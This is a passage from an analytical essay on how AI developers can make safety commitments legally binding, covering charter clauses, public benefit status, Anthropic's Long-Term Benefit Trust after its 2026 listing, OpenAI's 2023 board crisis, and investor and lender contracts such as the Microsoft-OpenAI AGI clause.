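The rulings in *Quickturn* and *Moelis* still allow a company to limit its board through its charter. Section 102(b)(1), in the Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter, lets a charter define and limit the powers of the company, its directors and its stockholders, as long as the terms are not contrary to state law. A charter could, for example, forbid the board to release a model without a particular safeguard. Neither a later board nor the stockholders could remove that clause alone, because section 242, in the *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation* subchapter, generally requires the board to propose an amendment and holders of a majority of the outstanding stock to approve it.

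The charter can also require a larger vote of directors or stockholders for some actions. Section 242(b)(4) then allows only the same larger vote to change that requirement, which closes the gap in the tiered policy. The legislature revised other parts of section 242 in 2026 but did not change this one.

The strength of a supermajority requirement depends on whether it applies to directors or stockholders. Suppose founders control 50.1 percent of the votes and the charter requires two thirds of the directors to approve a release without the safeguard. Under section 141(k), the holders of a majority of the votes can normally remove directors, so the founders could replace those who objected. If the charter instead requires two thirds of the stockholders' votes, the founders would need about a third of the votes they do not control.

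Under the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter, a charter may attach special voting powers and other rights to a class of stock, which could include a veto over certain releases. An amendment that would adversely change the class's special rights needs a majority of that class as well as the ordinary vote, so if the class consists of one share, its holder can block the amendment. A charter can also let a class elect its own director and give that director extra votes on a chosen matter. On a seven-member board where the other six have one vote each, a director with seven votes would decide the matter alone.

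Charters are slow to change, which is a problem if they contain technical detail. Section 102(d) partly solves this by allowing a charter term to depend on outside facts, including a decision by "any person or body", provided that the charter clearly sets out how those facts affect the term. A clause could forbid the release of any model above a stated capability until a named testing institute finds that its safeguards meet the institute's current standard. The institute could then update the standard every few months without a stockholder vote. This gives the institute a lot of power, and the drafter has to provide for the institute closing, losing its independence or refusing to test.

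### What public benefit status adds

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose charters state a public purpose. Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and that public purpose.

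Public benefit corporation (PBC) status gives directors more freedom to keep a costly promise. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example in an Associated Press article carried by Boston 25 News. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk would be a poor guardian of public debate, he said, their duties would have required them to accept his very high offer. Directors of a PBC could have weighed that concern. By the same reasoning, the directors of an AI developer that is a PBC could delay a profitable model because it might endanger people who are not shareholders.

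But the balancing duty does not tell directors what result to reach. They meet it if their decision is informed and disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning stock does not by itself make a director conflicted, so directors whose shares will rise when a model ships can usually vote on the release. A board that weakened a safeguard after a careful discussion of rivals, revenue and risk would almost certainly pass. (OpenAI's charter is stricter on safety and security questions, where directors must consider only the company's mission.)

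The people the public purpose is meant to protect cannot sue over how directors balance it against other interests. Directors owe them no duty based on that purpose, and section 367 reserves such suits for stockholders with at least 2 percent of the shares. In a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough if that is less than 2 percent. For a company worth $1 trillion, going public therefore lowers the minimum stake from $20 billion to $2 million. Several stockholders can also combine their holdings to reach the minimum. Even then, they have to show that the decision fell below the law's low standard for such decisions, and directors without a conflict of interest will often owe no damages because a company's charter can protect them from liability.

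A charter can make the balancing duty stricter by providing that a failure to balance counts as bad faith or disloyalty, which would remove that protection. It can also require the company to have its public benefit certified by an outside party, or to publish the progress statement that a public benefit corporation must give its stockholders at least every two years. Without such terms, the board chooses the objectives and measures in the statement and reports on its own success.

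PBC status has also become easier to drop. The 2013 law required two thirds of the outstanding stock to approve an amendment that removed the public purpose. Section 363 still contained a special voting rule in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017), but not in the 2020 version. A board and a simple majority of the stock can now end the status unless the charter requires more. There is little experience of how boards treat PBC status under pressure. The listed PBCs that the Associated Press names, including Warby Parker, Lemonade and Veeva Systems, are all much smaller than the leading AI developers.

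### One promise in five places

The table compares five places where a developer could put a promise such as "no release without safeguard X". It assumes the developer is a listed company whose charter, like many, lets the board amend the bylaws.

| Where the promise is | Who can undo it | How quickly | Who can sue if the company breaks it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published policy | A majority of the board | The same day | In practice nobody, over the promise itself |
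| Bylaw | The board, or the stockholders | The same day if the board acts | A stockholder, though a court may hold the bylaw invalid |
| Contract under section 122(18) | The company and the other party together | The same day if both agree, otherwise when the contract ends | The other party |
| Charter clause | The board plus a majority of the stock, or more if the charter requires it | Weeks or months, because stockholders must vote | A stockholder |
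| Charter clause with a class veto | The board, the stockholders and the holders of the special class | Weeks or months, and never if the class refuses | The holders of the special class, and probably other stockholders |

Putting a safety commitment in a bylaw rather than a policy may add little protection. Stockholders can always amend bylaws, and if the charter gives the board the same power, directors can delete the commitment at their next meeting. Lawyers disagree about whether stockholders can adopt a bylaw that a board with this power cannot amend. Even if they can, the bylaw may be invalid for lack of a fiduciary out, as the one in *CA* was.

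A contract is the quickest strong device to create, but its strength depends on the other party's willingness to enforce it. An investor who would profit from the model's release may agree to waive the promise within an hour. A party that refuses can seek the remedies available under the contract's governing law. If a court awards only money, the company can still release the model and pay damages.

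If the charter forbids the release, any stockholder, however small her holding, can ask a court to stop it under Section 124, which allows such suits when a company acts beyond its powers. The section also lets the state's attorney general sue over unauthorised business, which might cover a forbidden release if the charter expressly denied the company the power to make it. None of the five versions gives people the model might harm a right to sue merely because they are at risk.

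Stronger commitments also make mistakes harder to correct. Suppose a company has committed to safeguard X and its engineers find that Y works better. If the commitment is a board policy, the board can switch the same day. If it is a charter clause, a listed company has to send out a proposal and hold a stockholder meeting, and in the meantime either keep using X or hold the model back. A private company with a few large investors can often collect their written consents in days, which makes it easier both to correct a mistake and to abandon the commitment.

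### Should directors be able to give up their judgment?

Stockholders entrust their money to directors who are supposed to use their judgment as events unfold. *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a guide for lawyers, calls it a "cardinal precept" of Delaware law that directors, not stockholders, manage the company. Directors who have given up a decision by contract cannot respond to new information. NCS's directors saw a much better offer but could not accept it. Similarly, an AI developer's directors might learn that a safeguard they have promised to use creates a security hole.

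Defenders of charter limits reply that directors manage the company on terms that its owners may set. Stockholders approve charter amendments, and later investors can read the charter before they buy. In *Manti Holdings LLC v Authentix Acquisition Co Inct* (2021), the Delaware Supreme Court let well-informed stockholders with lawyers and bargaining power trade away their statutory right to have a court value their shares, though one judge dissented. The Delaware Code's *Agreements restricting discretion of directors* (2023) also lets a stockholder majority in a close corporation, which has few stockholders and no public market, restrict the board's discretion by written agreement. The stockholders who sign take over the directors' liability for decisions the agreement controls.

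The reply is convincing for a charter clause, which the owners could reject or account for in the price they paid for their shares. It is weaker for a contract under section 122(18), because a board and a single stockholder can bind everyone else without a stockholder vote. If the main worry is that current directors will impose their opinions on future owners, the 2024 amendment made that problem worse.

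The judges' usual remedy, the fiduciary out, is poorly suited to a safety promise because it would let directors break the promise in the situation it was made for. In the earlier example, a company with close rivals would lose 25 by pausing and 10 by breaking its pledge. Its directors could easily conclude in year three that their duty to stockholders required them to release the model, and with a fiduciary out they could do so lawfully. PBC status reduces the problem by allowing directors to put safety first, but it doesn't require them to. A charter limit avoids the problem because it takes the power to release the model away from the board.

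Stockholder consent makes a charter limit legitimate, but it also gives control over the limit to people who may gain from removing it. Stockholders bear much of the loss when the company pauses, while an accident may mostly harm people who own no stock. An ordinary charter clause therefore protects a safety promise from the board better than from the stockholders. A separate share class with a veto can protect it from both, provided that the holder does not also profit from the release.

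## Independent trustees and special shares

The holder of a share with special control rights is usually a trust or a foundation. Its rules can forbid the people who run it from owning the company's stock. How well such a share protects a safety commitment depends on which rights it carries.

Trustees who can elect directors can influence every board decision, including those nobody foresaw when the company wrote its charter. But this power works slowly. Suppose trustees elect four of seven directors, and the board wants to drop the company's duty to stop training a model. The trustees can urge their four directors to vote no, but those directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders, not to the trust, and may disagree. The trustees then have to find and elect replacements, and the model may be finished by then.

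Trustees with a veto over amendments to a particular policy can keep its existing text in force simply by refusing changes, but the veto does not help with dangers the text leaves out. A right to advance notice gives trustees time to use their other rights, though it blocks nothing by itself. A week's notice, for example, is of little use to trustees who need a month to replace a director.

### Reuters and Meta

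The news agency Reuters has one of the oldest devices of this kind. Its owners adopted Trust Principles in 1941 to protect its independence, and when Reuters went public in 1984, a company run by trustees received a Founders Share. Thomson Reuters, formed by a merger in 2008, kept the arrangement. If a buyer without the trustees' approval acquires 15 percent of the voting shares or tries to control 30 percent, the Founders Share lets the trustees cast enough votes to defeat the buyer, together with the Thomson family if necessary. These triggers are easy to check, which leaves little room to argue about whether the veto applies.

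Under the Trust Principles, Reuters must never pass into the hands of any one interest, group or faction, yet the merger would give the Thomson family's holding company about 53 percent of the combined business. The trustees approved it because they believed the family would uphold the principles. They may well have been right, and the principles now cover the whole merged company, but the trustees had waived their most concrete rule for an attractive buyer.

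Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts, has independent funding but little power over policy. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust in 2019 to pay for the board, so that the company could not cut off funding after an unwelcome ruling. The board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its recommendations on general policy are only advice. On 7 January 2025 Meta announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful conduct. The board had no vote on the rules and could not stop either change. In April it criticised Meta for acting hastily and for publishing nothing about whether it had first studied the effects on human rights.

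### Anthropic's trust before the listing

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has power over who sits on the company's board. Anthropic created a special class of stock for the trust, Class T, when it closed a funding round in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and arrangements meant to keep them free of any financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by the lawyers who drafted the design, explains that the trustees would elect a gradually increasing number of directors so that the company could learn how the trust worked before the trust controlled the board.

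By October 2026 the trust had the right to elect four of the seven directors. loops (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer, worked out the details from the company's charter in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Common stockholders elected two directors, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, his sister Daniela Amodei. Investors holding preferred stock elected one. One of the trust's seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. The charter let the chief executive break a tie, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest. So for about five months, Dario Amodei could have won a vote that split along those lines, even though the trust had the right to elect a majority.

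### What changed in November 2026

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November, after a sale that valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Its new charter has five classes of common stock. The public can buy Class A, which carries one vote per share. Business partners such as Amazon and Google hold Class N, which generally has no vote. The remaining three classes give control but no share of the profits.

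- Class T is still a single share held by the trust, which uses it to elect directors. It has no expiry date, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports.
- Class F is a single share held by a company that belongs to the seven co-founders. It has 50.1 percent of the votes on almost everything stockholders decide, including the election of directors the trust does not choose, and issuing more stock cannot dilute it.
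- Class E is for employees other than the founders, who can use it to vote only on limited matters, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*.

The seven founders have one vote each on how to use the Class F share. A majority usually decides, though some decisions need more. If they cannot reach a majority, the share's votes generally divide in the same proportions as those of the Class A holders. Dario Amodei therefore needs the support of at least three other founders to control the 50.1 percent.

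The prospectus accurately describes the trust's directors as a majority of the board, but that description leaves out a condition on the seventh seat, which Boston 25 News explains.

| Seats on the board | Before the listing | After the listing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The trust alone chooses | 4, one of them empty | 3 |
| Other stockholders choose | 3 | 3, with the founders holding 50.1% of the votes |
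| The trust nominates, and the board's nominating committee must consent | None | 1 |

The nominating committee must also consent before anyone can remove the seventh director, and the founders are expected to control that committee. So the trust can't assemble a majority that the founders find unacceptable. The founders can't put their own candidate in the seventh seat either, because only the trust can nominate candidates for it. If the two sides never agree on a candidate, the seat may stay empty and the board may split three to three.

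The trust's power over the board helped the founders get onto that committee. Under Nasdaq's rules, Anthropic is a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of the board, which means it does not need an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee.

The trust's three secure seats would give it more power if the charter required more than a simple majority to weaken a safety policy. With a simple majority, four directors can outvote the trust's three. Under the tiered policy's two-thirds rule, those three could block a weakening by voting together, which would give the trust a veto without electing anyone new.

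### When the founders leave

The founders lose the Class F share if too few of them remain. Libnanews, citing the final prospectus, says the process starts once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days. The company takes the share back without payment after a further 450 days. Two remaining founders could therefore keep control of most stockholder votes for about a year and a half. The class can also end in other ways, such as the founders dissolving the company that holds the share.

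After that, the trust keeps its appointment rights and Class A holders elect the other directors. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust will then run Anthropic. The arrangement is sensible if the founders are more committed to safety than their successors, but the trust gets its full power too late if the founders themselves want to weaken a commitment.

The board will also change to staggered terms once Class F ends, with about a third of the directors up for election each year. This slows a hostile takeover, but it could also slow the trustees, since Delaware law normally lets stockholders remove directors with staggered terms only for misconduct or other good cause. A charter can allow removal without cause, and a trust that relies on replacing directors needs that provision.

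### Who can overrule the trust

The 2023 design let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required share would rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic presented this as a failsafe for an experiment, which is reasonable when five people whom no one else elected are about to control a company. But investors who dislike a costly safety decision could also use it to remove the people responsible.

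AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had never shown the trust could do anything stockholders opposed. AI Lab Watch later obtained the charter from Delaware and learned from it what votes were needed to change the provisions on the trust. This was mildly reassuring, but *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* concluded that most of the stockholders' power probably came from the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

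Later commentators seem to contradict one another about who can overrule the trust. Fortune (2026), citing a paper comparing Anthropic with OpenAI, reported in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. In October, loops found nothing in the charter that let stockholders override the trustees. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required both the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes.

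Both can be right, because the charter governs the share and the trust agreement governs the people who hold it. Suppose the charter forbids anyone to cancel the share without the trust's consent, but the trust agreement lets, say, 85 percent of stockholders rewrite the rules for choosing trustees. Stockholders could then install friendlier trustees and get their consent to cancel the share. Similarly, loops reasoned that any mechanism for dismantling the trust had to be in the trust agreement, and noted that a separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might restrict how the trustees used their share.

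Mowshowitz, after a detailed reading of the listing prospectus, says that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. That would explain why employees have a class of stock that votes on only a few matters. His summary does not give the majorities they need, and the strength of the trust depends heavily on them. If he is right, the power to override the trust has moved from investors to insiders. Amazon, Google and the public could not remove the trust by themselves, which is a real gain over the 2023 design, but the founders and employees, whose decisions the trust is meant to check, could remove it together.

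Anthropic also planned for the loss of the Class T share. According to KSL, the filing describes such provisions as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if someone with no commitment to the company's mission obtained the share, directors would have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. Those provisions mostly require directors to balance competing interests, which a board can do while weakening a safeguard.

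### Where the trustees must agree

Very few of the trust's powers apply directly to safety policy. The table draws on Anthropic's published policy and its corporate documents. The notice right comes from the charter as it stood in October 2026.

| Decision | The trustees' part |
| --- | --- |
| Amending the Responsible Scaling Policy | The board consults them |
| Approving a Risk Report that relies heavily on risks rivals already create | They must approve, as must the board |
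| Approving other Risk Reports | No approval needed from them |
| Transferring a sufficiently capable model, or a majority of the shares | They receive advance notice |
| Dismissing the chief executive | None directly, since the board decides |

Some Risk Reports require the trust's approval, which is the closest thing it has to a veto over a safety decision. The requirement applies where a company under competitive pressure is most likely to lower its standards. But it is written in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the board can amend after only consulting the trustees. If the board expected the trustees to refuse, it could delete the requirement and then approve the report without them. The trustees could respond by replacing their three directors, but the other four would still have a majority.

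Moving the approval right into the charter would close this gap, as would barring the board from reducing their role without the trustees' consent. Either change would still allow test methods and thresholds to be updated.

Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis thinks the trust has limited power to hold Anthropic to account. He told the Associated Press, in an article carried by Boston 25 News, that trustees who disagree with a decision "will have to go through the effort of removing directors" and may be unable to remove a majority.

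### November 2023 at OpenAI

OpenAI's directors had more direct power than Anthropic's trustees have, but their attempt to remove the chief executive failed. They sat on a nonprofit board that controlled the company, could dismiss the chief executive, and had no duty to increase profits for investors. On 17 November 2023 the board fired Sam Altman, saying that it had lost confidence in him. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, offered to hire him and any staff who followed, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them held equity in the company, which was worth over $80 billion. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts that Altman was chief executive again five days after the firing, and that two of the directors who had fired him resigned.

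No court overturned the board's decision, and the law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the events and found that the directors had acted within their discretion. The directors lost because their legal power covered the company but could not keep its employees, who accounted for most of its value and were about to leave. If nearly all of them left, the directors would control an organisation that could neither build advanced AI nor make it safe.

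The crisis is weaker evidence about safety commitments than people often assume. WilmerHale also found that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. Employees were choosing between a popular chief executive and a board that gave them and the public very little explanation for dismissing him. They might have behaved differently if the board had named a dangerous model and a rule against releasing it.

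*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2025) builds a broader argument on the episode. It takes the term "amoral drift" from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it for a problem with takeovers. Shareholders may prefer a company to avoid some profitable harm, but each owns too little to decide the outcome, so each sells to a bidder who offers more and intends to do the harm. The paper applies this idea to AI developers that try to protect a social mission through unusual governance. Investors and employees with large financial stakes supply money and skills the company needs, so they can push it towards profit whatever its charter provides.

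Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients in 2023 that a crisis like OpenAI's could not happen at Anthropic. His claim is fairly convincing with regard to a sudden dismissal, because the trustees cannot fire the chief executive and the directors must weigh stockholders' interests. But the trust avoids such a crisis partly because it has less power to start one. This reassures investors, but should be less reassuring to anyone relying on the trust to stop a release.

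A better reply to the *Review* is that skilled employees can push for caution as well as against it. Jan Leike, who had led safety work at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and moved to Anthropic. A company that recruits people by promising caution may lose them if it breaks the promise. The strength of this effect depends on how many of them would give up a large amount of stock over a broken promise, and a single well-known departure is little evidence of that.

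Trustees can also choose powers that are harder to defeat. Firing a chief executive works only if the staff accept a new one and keep working. Vetoing an amendment leaves managers in place and products on sale, so employees have less reason to revolt, though they would have more if the veto stopped the company's next model. Even so, a veto with published reasons would probably have survived the pressure that defeated OpenAI's board.

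In the crisis, OpenAI's chief executive and staff stood together against the people with formal authority. Under the override that Mowshowitz describes, a similar alliance of founders and employees at Anthropic might be able to remove the trust lawfully. A high threshold may not prevent this. The more than 700 signatures came from about 91 percent of OpenAI's 770 staff, who would have met even a 90 percent requirement if they had voted as they signed.

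### Would the trustees act?

Trustees can object only to what they know about. The notice rights we found cover the transfer of a powerful model or of the company's ownership, but the more likely threats are a raised threshold, a narrower definition or an optimistic test result. To catch these, trustees need early access to draft amendments and raw evaluation results, and the right to question staff without managers present.

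Trustees also need time and help. Lichtenberg lists four trustees in October 2026, with a fifth seat empty. The chair, Neil Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. People with jobs like these cannot check long technical reports alone. If Anthropic's employees brief them, they will tend to see the risks as Anthropic does, and their approval will add little to the board's. Hiring a few technical staff whom Anthropic cannot dismiss would help the trust more than adding another eminent trustee.

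The other two trustees are Ben Bernanke, whom Anthropic introduced as a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. All four have extensive experience of institutions or science, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. This may matter more when the trustees judge whether a Risk Report is honest, where their approval counts, than when they choose directors.

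The trust's strongest feature is its independence. The Class T share pays nothing, and the trustees cannot sell it. Each founder, by contrast, holds about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. A safety decision that lowered the price by 10 percent would reduce each founder's holding by about $2 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which weakens their incentive to avoid such a decision but does not remove it.

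The trustees elect their own successors, so managers do not formally choose them. But their terms last only one year, and turnover has been quick. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had joined, but by October he was no longer one of the four trustees, two of whom had joined since June. New trustees have had little time to learn where the company's safety work is weak, or to gain the confidence to contradict people who know far more about it.

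There is little public evidence of how willing the trustees are to use their powers, and the vacant board seat is a small piece of it. Filling the seat before the listing would have given the trust's directors an actual majority without a dispute over any particular model. The trustees may have struggled to find a candidate without conflicts of interest, but they still had not filled the seat five months after the resignation.

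## Writing commitments into contracts with investors, lenders, customers and governments

A developer can also use a contract to let an outsider block a weakening of its safeguards. In return for money or business, it promises an investor, lender, customer or government agency that it will keep certain safeguards, and the other party can go to court if it doesn't. That party usually has its own money at stake, so it has a reason to watch the developer closely, but it may also have a reason to overlook a breach.

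### How a covenant works

Suppose a developer borrows $2 billion for five years and promises the lenders that its safety framework will stay at least as strict as it was on the day of signing. This promise is a covenant, a contractual commitment to do or not do something while the contract lasts.

Because the lenders can't see inside the company, a senior officer certifies each quarter that it has kept the covenant, and the company must tell the lenders within a few days if it has not. The contract defines a breach and often gives the borrower time to fix it, perhaps 30 days. This grace period is reasonable for a late report but much less so for weak protection of model weights, because nobody can recall weights that thieves have copied.

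After a breach, the lenders might demand the $2 billion back early, refuse further loans, claim damages (money for their losses) or ask a court for an injunction (an order to do something or stop doing it). A customer would more likely end the contract and buy elsewhere.

The lenders can also forgive the breach. A waiver is an agreement not to enforce a promise, usually on one occasion, while an amendment changes the promise itself. When many lenders share a loan, those holding more than half of the debt can usually agree to either for all of them, though changes to basic terms such as the interest rate need the consent of each lender affected. Lenders routinely grant waivers, often for a fee. A company that has promised its lenders to keep a safeguard for five years may therefore be able to get released within a week, and the people the safeguard protects may never hear of it.

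### Why damages fit badly

Contract damages normally put the party that received a promise where it would have been if the other side had kept it. In the earlier example, a company with close rivals would lose 25 by pausing and 10 by breaking its pledge. If it had made the pledge in a contract with an investor, a court would award the investor nothing, because releasing the model raises the value of the investor's shares. A customer that had to switch suppliers might prove a loss of 2, which would raise the company's loss from breaking the pledge to 12, still far less than the 25 it would lose by pausing. If the release also exposed strangers to expected losses of 100, the court would not count those losses, because the strangers are not parties to the contract.

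The two sides could agree in advance that the company pays 20 for a breach, which would be enough to change its choice. But American courts refuse to enforce a fixed sum that works as a penalty rather than a reasonable estimate of the other side's loss. Some lenders instead raise the interest rate when a borrower misses a target. An injunction suits a safety promise better because it can stop the release. But judges grant one only if money would be an inadequate remedy, and a party that profits from the release will struggle to show that it needs protection from it.

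An outsider can sometimes enforce a contract as a third-party beneficiary. American law requires that the parties intended to give her that right, not just that she would benefit. In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), companies had promised the federal government that they would hire unemployed residents of East Los Angeles. The California Supreme Court held that the residents could not sue when the companies did not provide the jobs. Commercial contracts also commonly exclude third-party rights altogether.

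Naming one party to enforce a commitment is more practical than giving everyone at risk from a developer's models a right to sue. The broader right would expose the developer to lawsuits from almost anybody, including rivals' allies and people with fanciful theories, so few developers would agree to it. Landowners name a single enforcer in conservation easements, in which they promise a land trust that they will not build on their land. The trust would not profit from construction, and it can sue a later owner who starts building.

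A named enforcer should sign the contract as a party. If it is only a beneficiary, the parties can usually change or cancel its rights until it has relied on them, sued to enforce them or formally accepted them, unless the contract says otherwise. The enforcer also needs money and a duty to act. Trustees for bondholders, who enforce loan terms for thousands of scattered investors, often do little before a default because their contracts give them few duties until then.

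### Microsoft and OpenAI

Investors are best placed to demand a safety covenant, because a developer needs their money before it can train anything. But they gain the most when a model ships early. Microsoft, which invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, accepted a contract term that could have cut off its access to OpenAI's most valuable technology.

The clause concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, received commercial rights only to pre-AGI technology. If OpenAI built AGI, its nonprofit board could decide what to do with it without owing Microsoft a licence. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the two companies rewrote this arrangement.

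| Version | Who decides that AGI has arrived | What Microsoft then loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before October 2025 | OpenAI | Its rights to the new technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, if an independent expert panel agrees | Exclusivity, its share of revenue and access to research methods, but not its licence to models and products, which runs through 2032 |
| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing |

The companies had already moved away from the public definition of AGI. Willison cites a December 2024 report that they had privately agreed to treat AGI as reached only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its early investors. This profit test is easier to apply than the public definition's "most economically valuable work", but it doesn't measure how dangerous a system is.

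Under the original term, OpenAI alone could declare AGI, and Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried it would do so prematurely. Microsoft could press for a change when OpenAI needed its approval to restructure as a for-profit company. OpenAI stood to lose as much as $10 billion in funding if it did not complete the conversion by the end of 2025, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. The new agreement, which OpenAI (2025) announced in October, added the expert panel and extended Microsoft's licence to models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".

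On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft stated that their contract's definition of AGI and its process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it remained the same. Two months later, they had removed both. OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* describes Microsoft's concern that this would violate their contract. Microsoft was considering legal action, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). In the settlement that followed, Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights and OpenAI gave up the AGI clause. OpenAI (2026) described the remaining revenue payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

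The AGI term was the clearest contractual limit on what an investor could claim from a very powerful system, and OpenAI and Microsoft could trade it for cloud-computing rights because nobody else had to agree. Microsoft threatened to sue over its exclusivity, which was worth a great deal to it, but neither company had a comparable reason to defend the AGI term on the public's behalf. The public may not have lost much when the companies traded the term away in April, since the expert panel was six months old, the trigger was vague, and OpenAI had a commercial motive for declaring AGI early.

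An investor's contract can also undermine a safety promise made elsewhere. OpenAI promises in its charter that if a rival comes close to building AGI safely first, it will stop competing with that rival and start assisting it. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, made this promise his main safety demand when Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, according to his notes. As the deal closed, he found that Microsoft had received a veto over OpenAI merging with such a rival, as Tech Brew recounts from a *New Yorker* investigation. Amodei now runs a competitor, so he is not a neutral witness, but an investor that did not want its money to go to a rival would naturally ask for such a veto.

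### Lenders and customers

A lender has more reason than a shareholder to avoid risks that could make the company fail. If it lends $100 million for a year at 8 percent, it receives at most $108 million, however well the company does. Suppose releasing a model early could double the company's value but raises its chance of failing from 2 percent to 4 percent. Shareholders may welcome the gamble, while the lender bears more risk for no extra return. But the lender cares about safety only insofar as it affects repayment. If a long pause raised the chance of failure to 6 percent, the lender would prefer the early release.

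A lender's covenant also ends when the loan is repaid, so a developer that dislikes it can escape by borrowing elsewhere to repay the loan. This is easiest when investors are enthusiastic about the company, which is also when competition is likely to be fiercest. Borrowers have found subtler ways to evade covenants too.

Customers can demand information more easily than control. A bank that builds its services on a model could require 60 days' notice before the developer changes a safeguard, and the right to leave without penalty if it objects. Under European data-protection law, a company that processes personal data for business customers must already tell them before it brings in a new subcontractor and let them object. Notice of a safeguard change would reach many people at once and be hard to keep secret. Its main weakness is that customers care most about safeguards that protect them.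 A bank would want to know about changes in how the model handles its data, but it would gain little from enforcing a promise to stop other users from building biological weapons.

Distributors have more power because they can withhold a product from their own customers without suing anyone. According to TechStory, Microsoft offered xAI's Grok 4 only to selected business customers in a private preview after tests reportedly found serious problems. This shows a distributor can slow a release when its own reputation is at risk.

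Microsoft's joint review with OpenAI has a less encouraging record. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the two companies had set up a Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to examine powerful models before release. Yet Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises the *New Yorker* investigation, says that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. If the report is right, OpenAI knew of the problem and objected, but was poorly placed to do more because it depended on Microsoft for money and computing power.

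### DeepMind and Ben & Jerry's

A company about to be sold has unusual bargaining power, since the buyer may accept limits to secure the deal. When Google bought the London AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, the founders obtained a promise that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an agreement to create an ethics board. The *Economist*'s magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that the parties had also signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which would have put any AGI that DeepMind built under the board's control. Google never disclosed who sat on the board.

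The founders then negotiated for years for a separate legal structure with independent oversight. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without agreeing to one. In February 2025 Google also dropped a pledge in its own AI principles not to develop AI for weapons.

By then Google controlled both sides of any agreement with DeepMind. It paid the laboratory's bills and could choose the directors who would have had to sue to enforce the agreement. When a buyer makes a promise to a company it later acquires, the promise needs an enforcer that the buyer does not control after the sale.

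When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the merger agreement created an independent board with primary responsibility for the brand's social mission and left finances and operations to Unilever. The independent directors could choose their own successors and enforce the agreement in court.

The independent board of Ben & Jerry's first sued Unilever in 2022, to stop it from selling the brand's business in Israel to a local company. A federal judge refused to block the sale while the case continued, because Ben & Jerry's had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The parties settled that December. In November 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of suppressing its statements on Gaza and other political subjects. Unilever denied wrongdoing.

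In December 2025 Unilever separated its ice cream business into a new company, Magnum, and kept 19.9 percent of the shares. Ben & Jerry's merger agreement remained in force under the new owner, but the dispute shifted to the independent board that enforces it. Directors from that board went to court to challenge Magnum's plans to appoint new directors, as Marrow reports in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. The brand's charitable foundation won permission to join the suit in March 2026, after Magnum stopped its funding. Magnum said it remained committed to the foundation and that its governance changes were "wholly aligned with the merger agreement".

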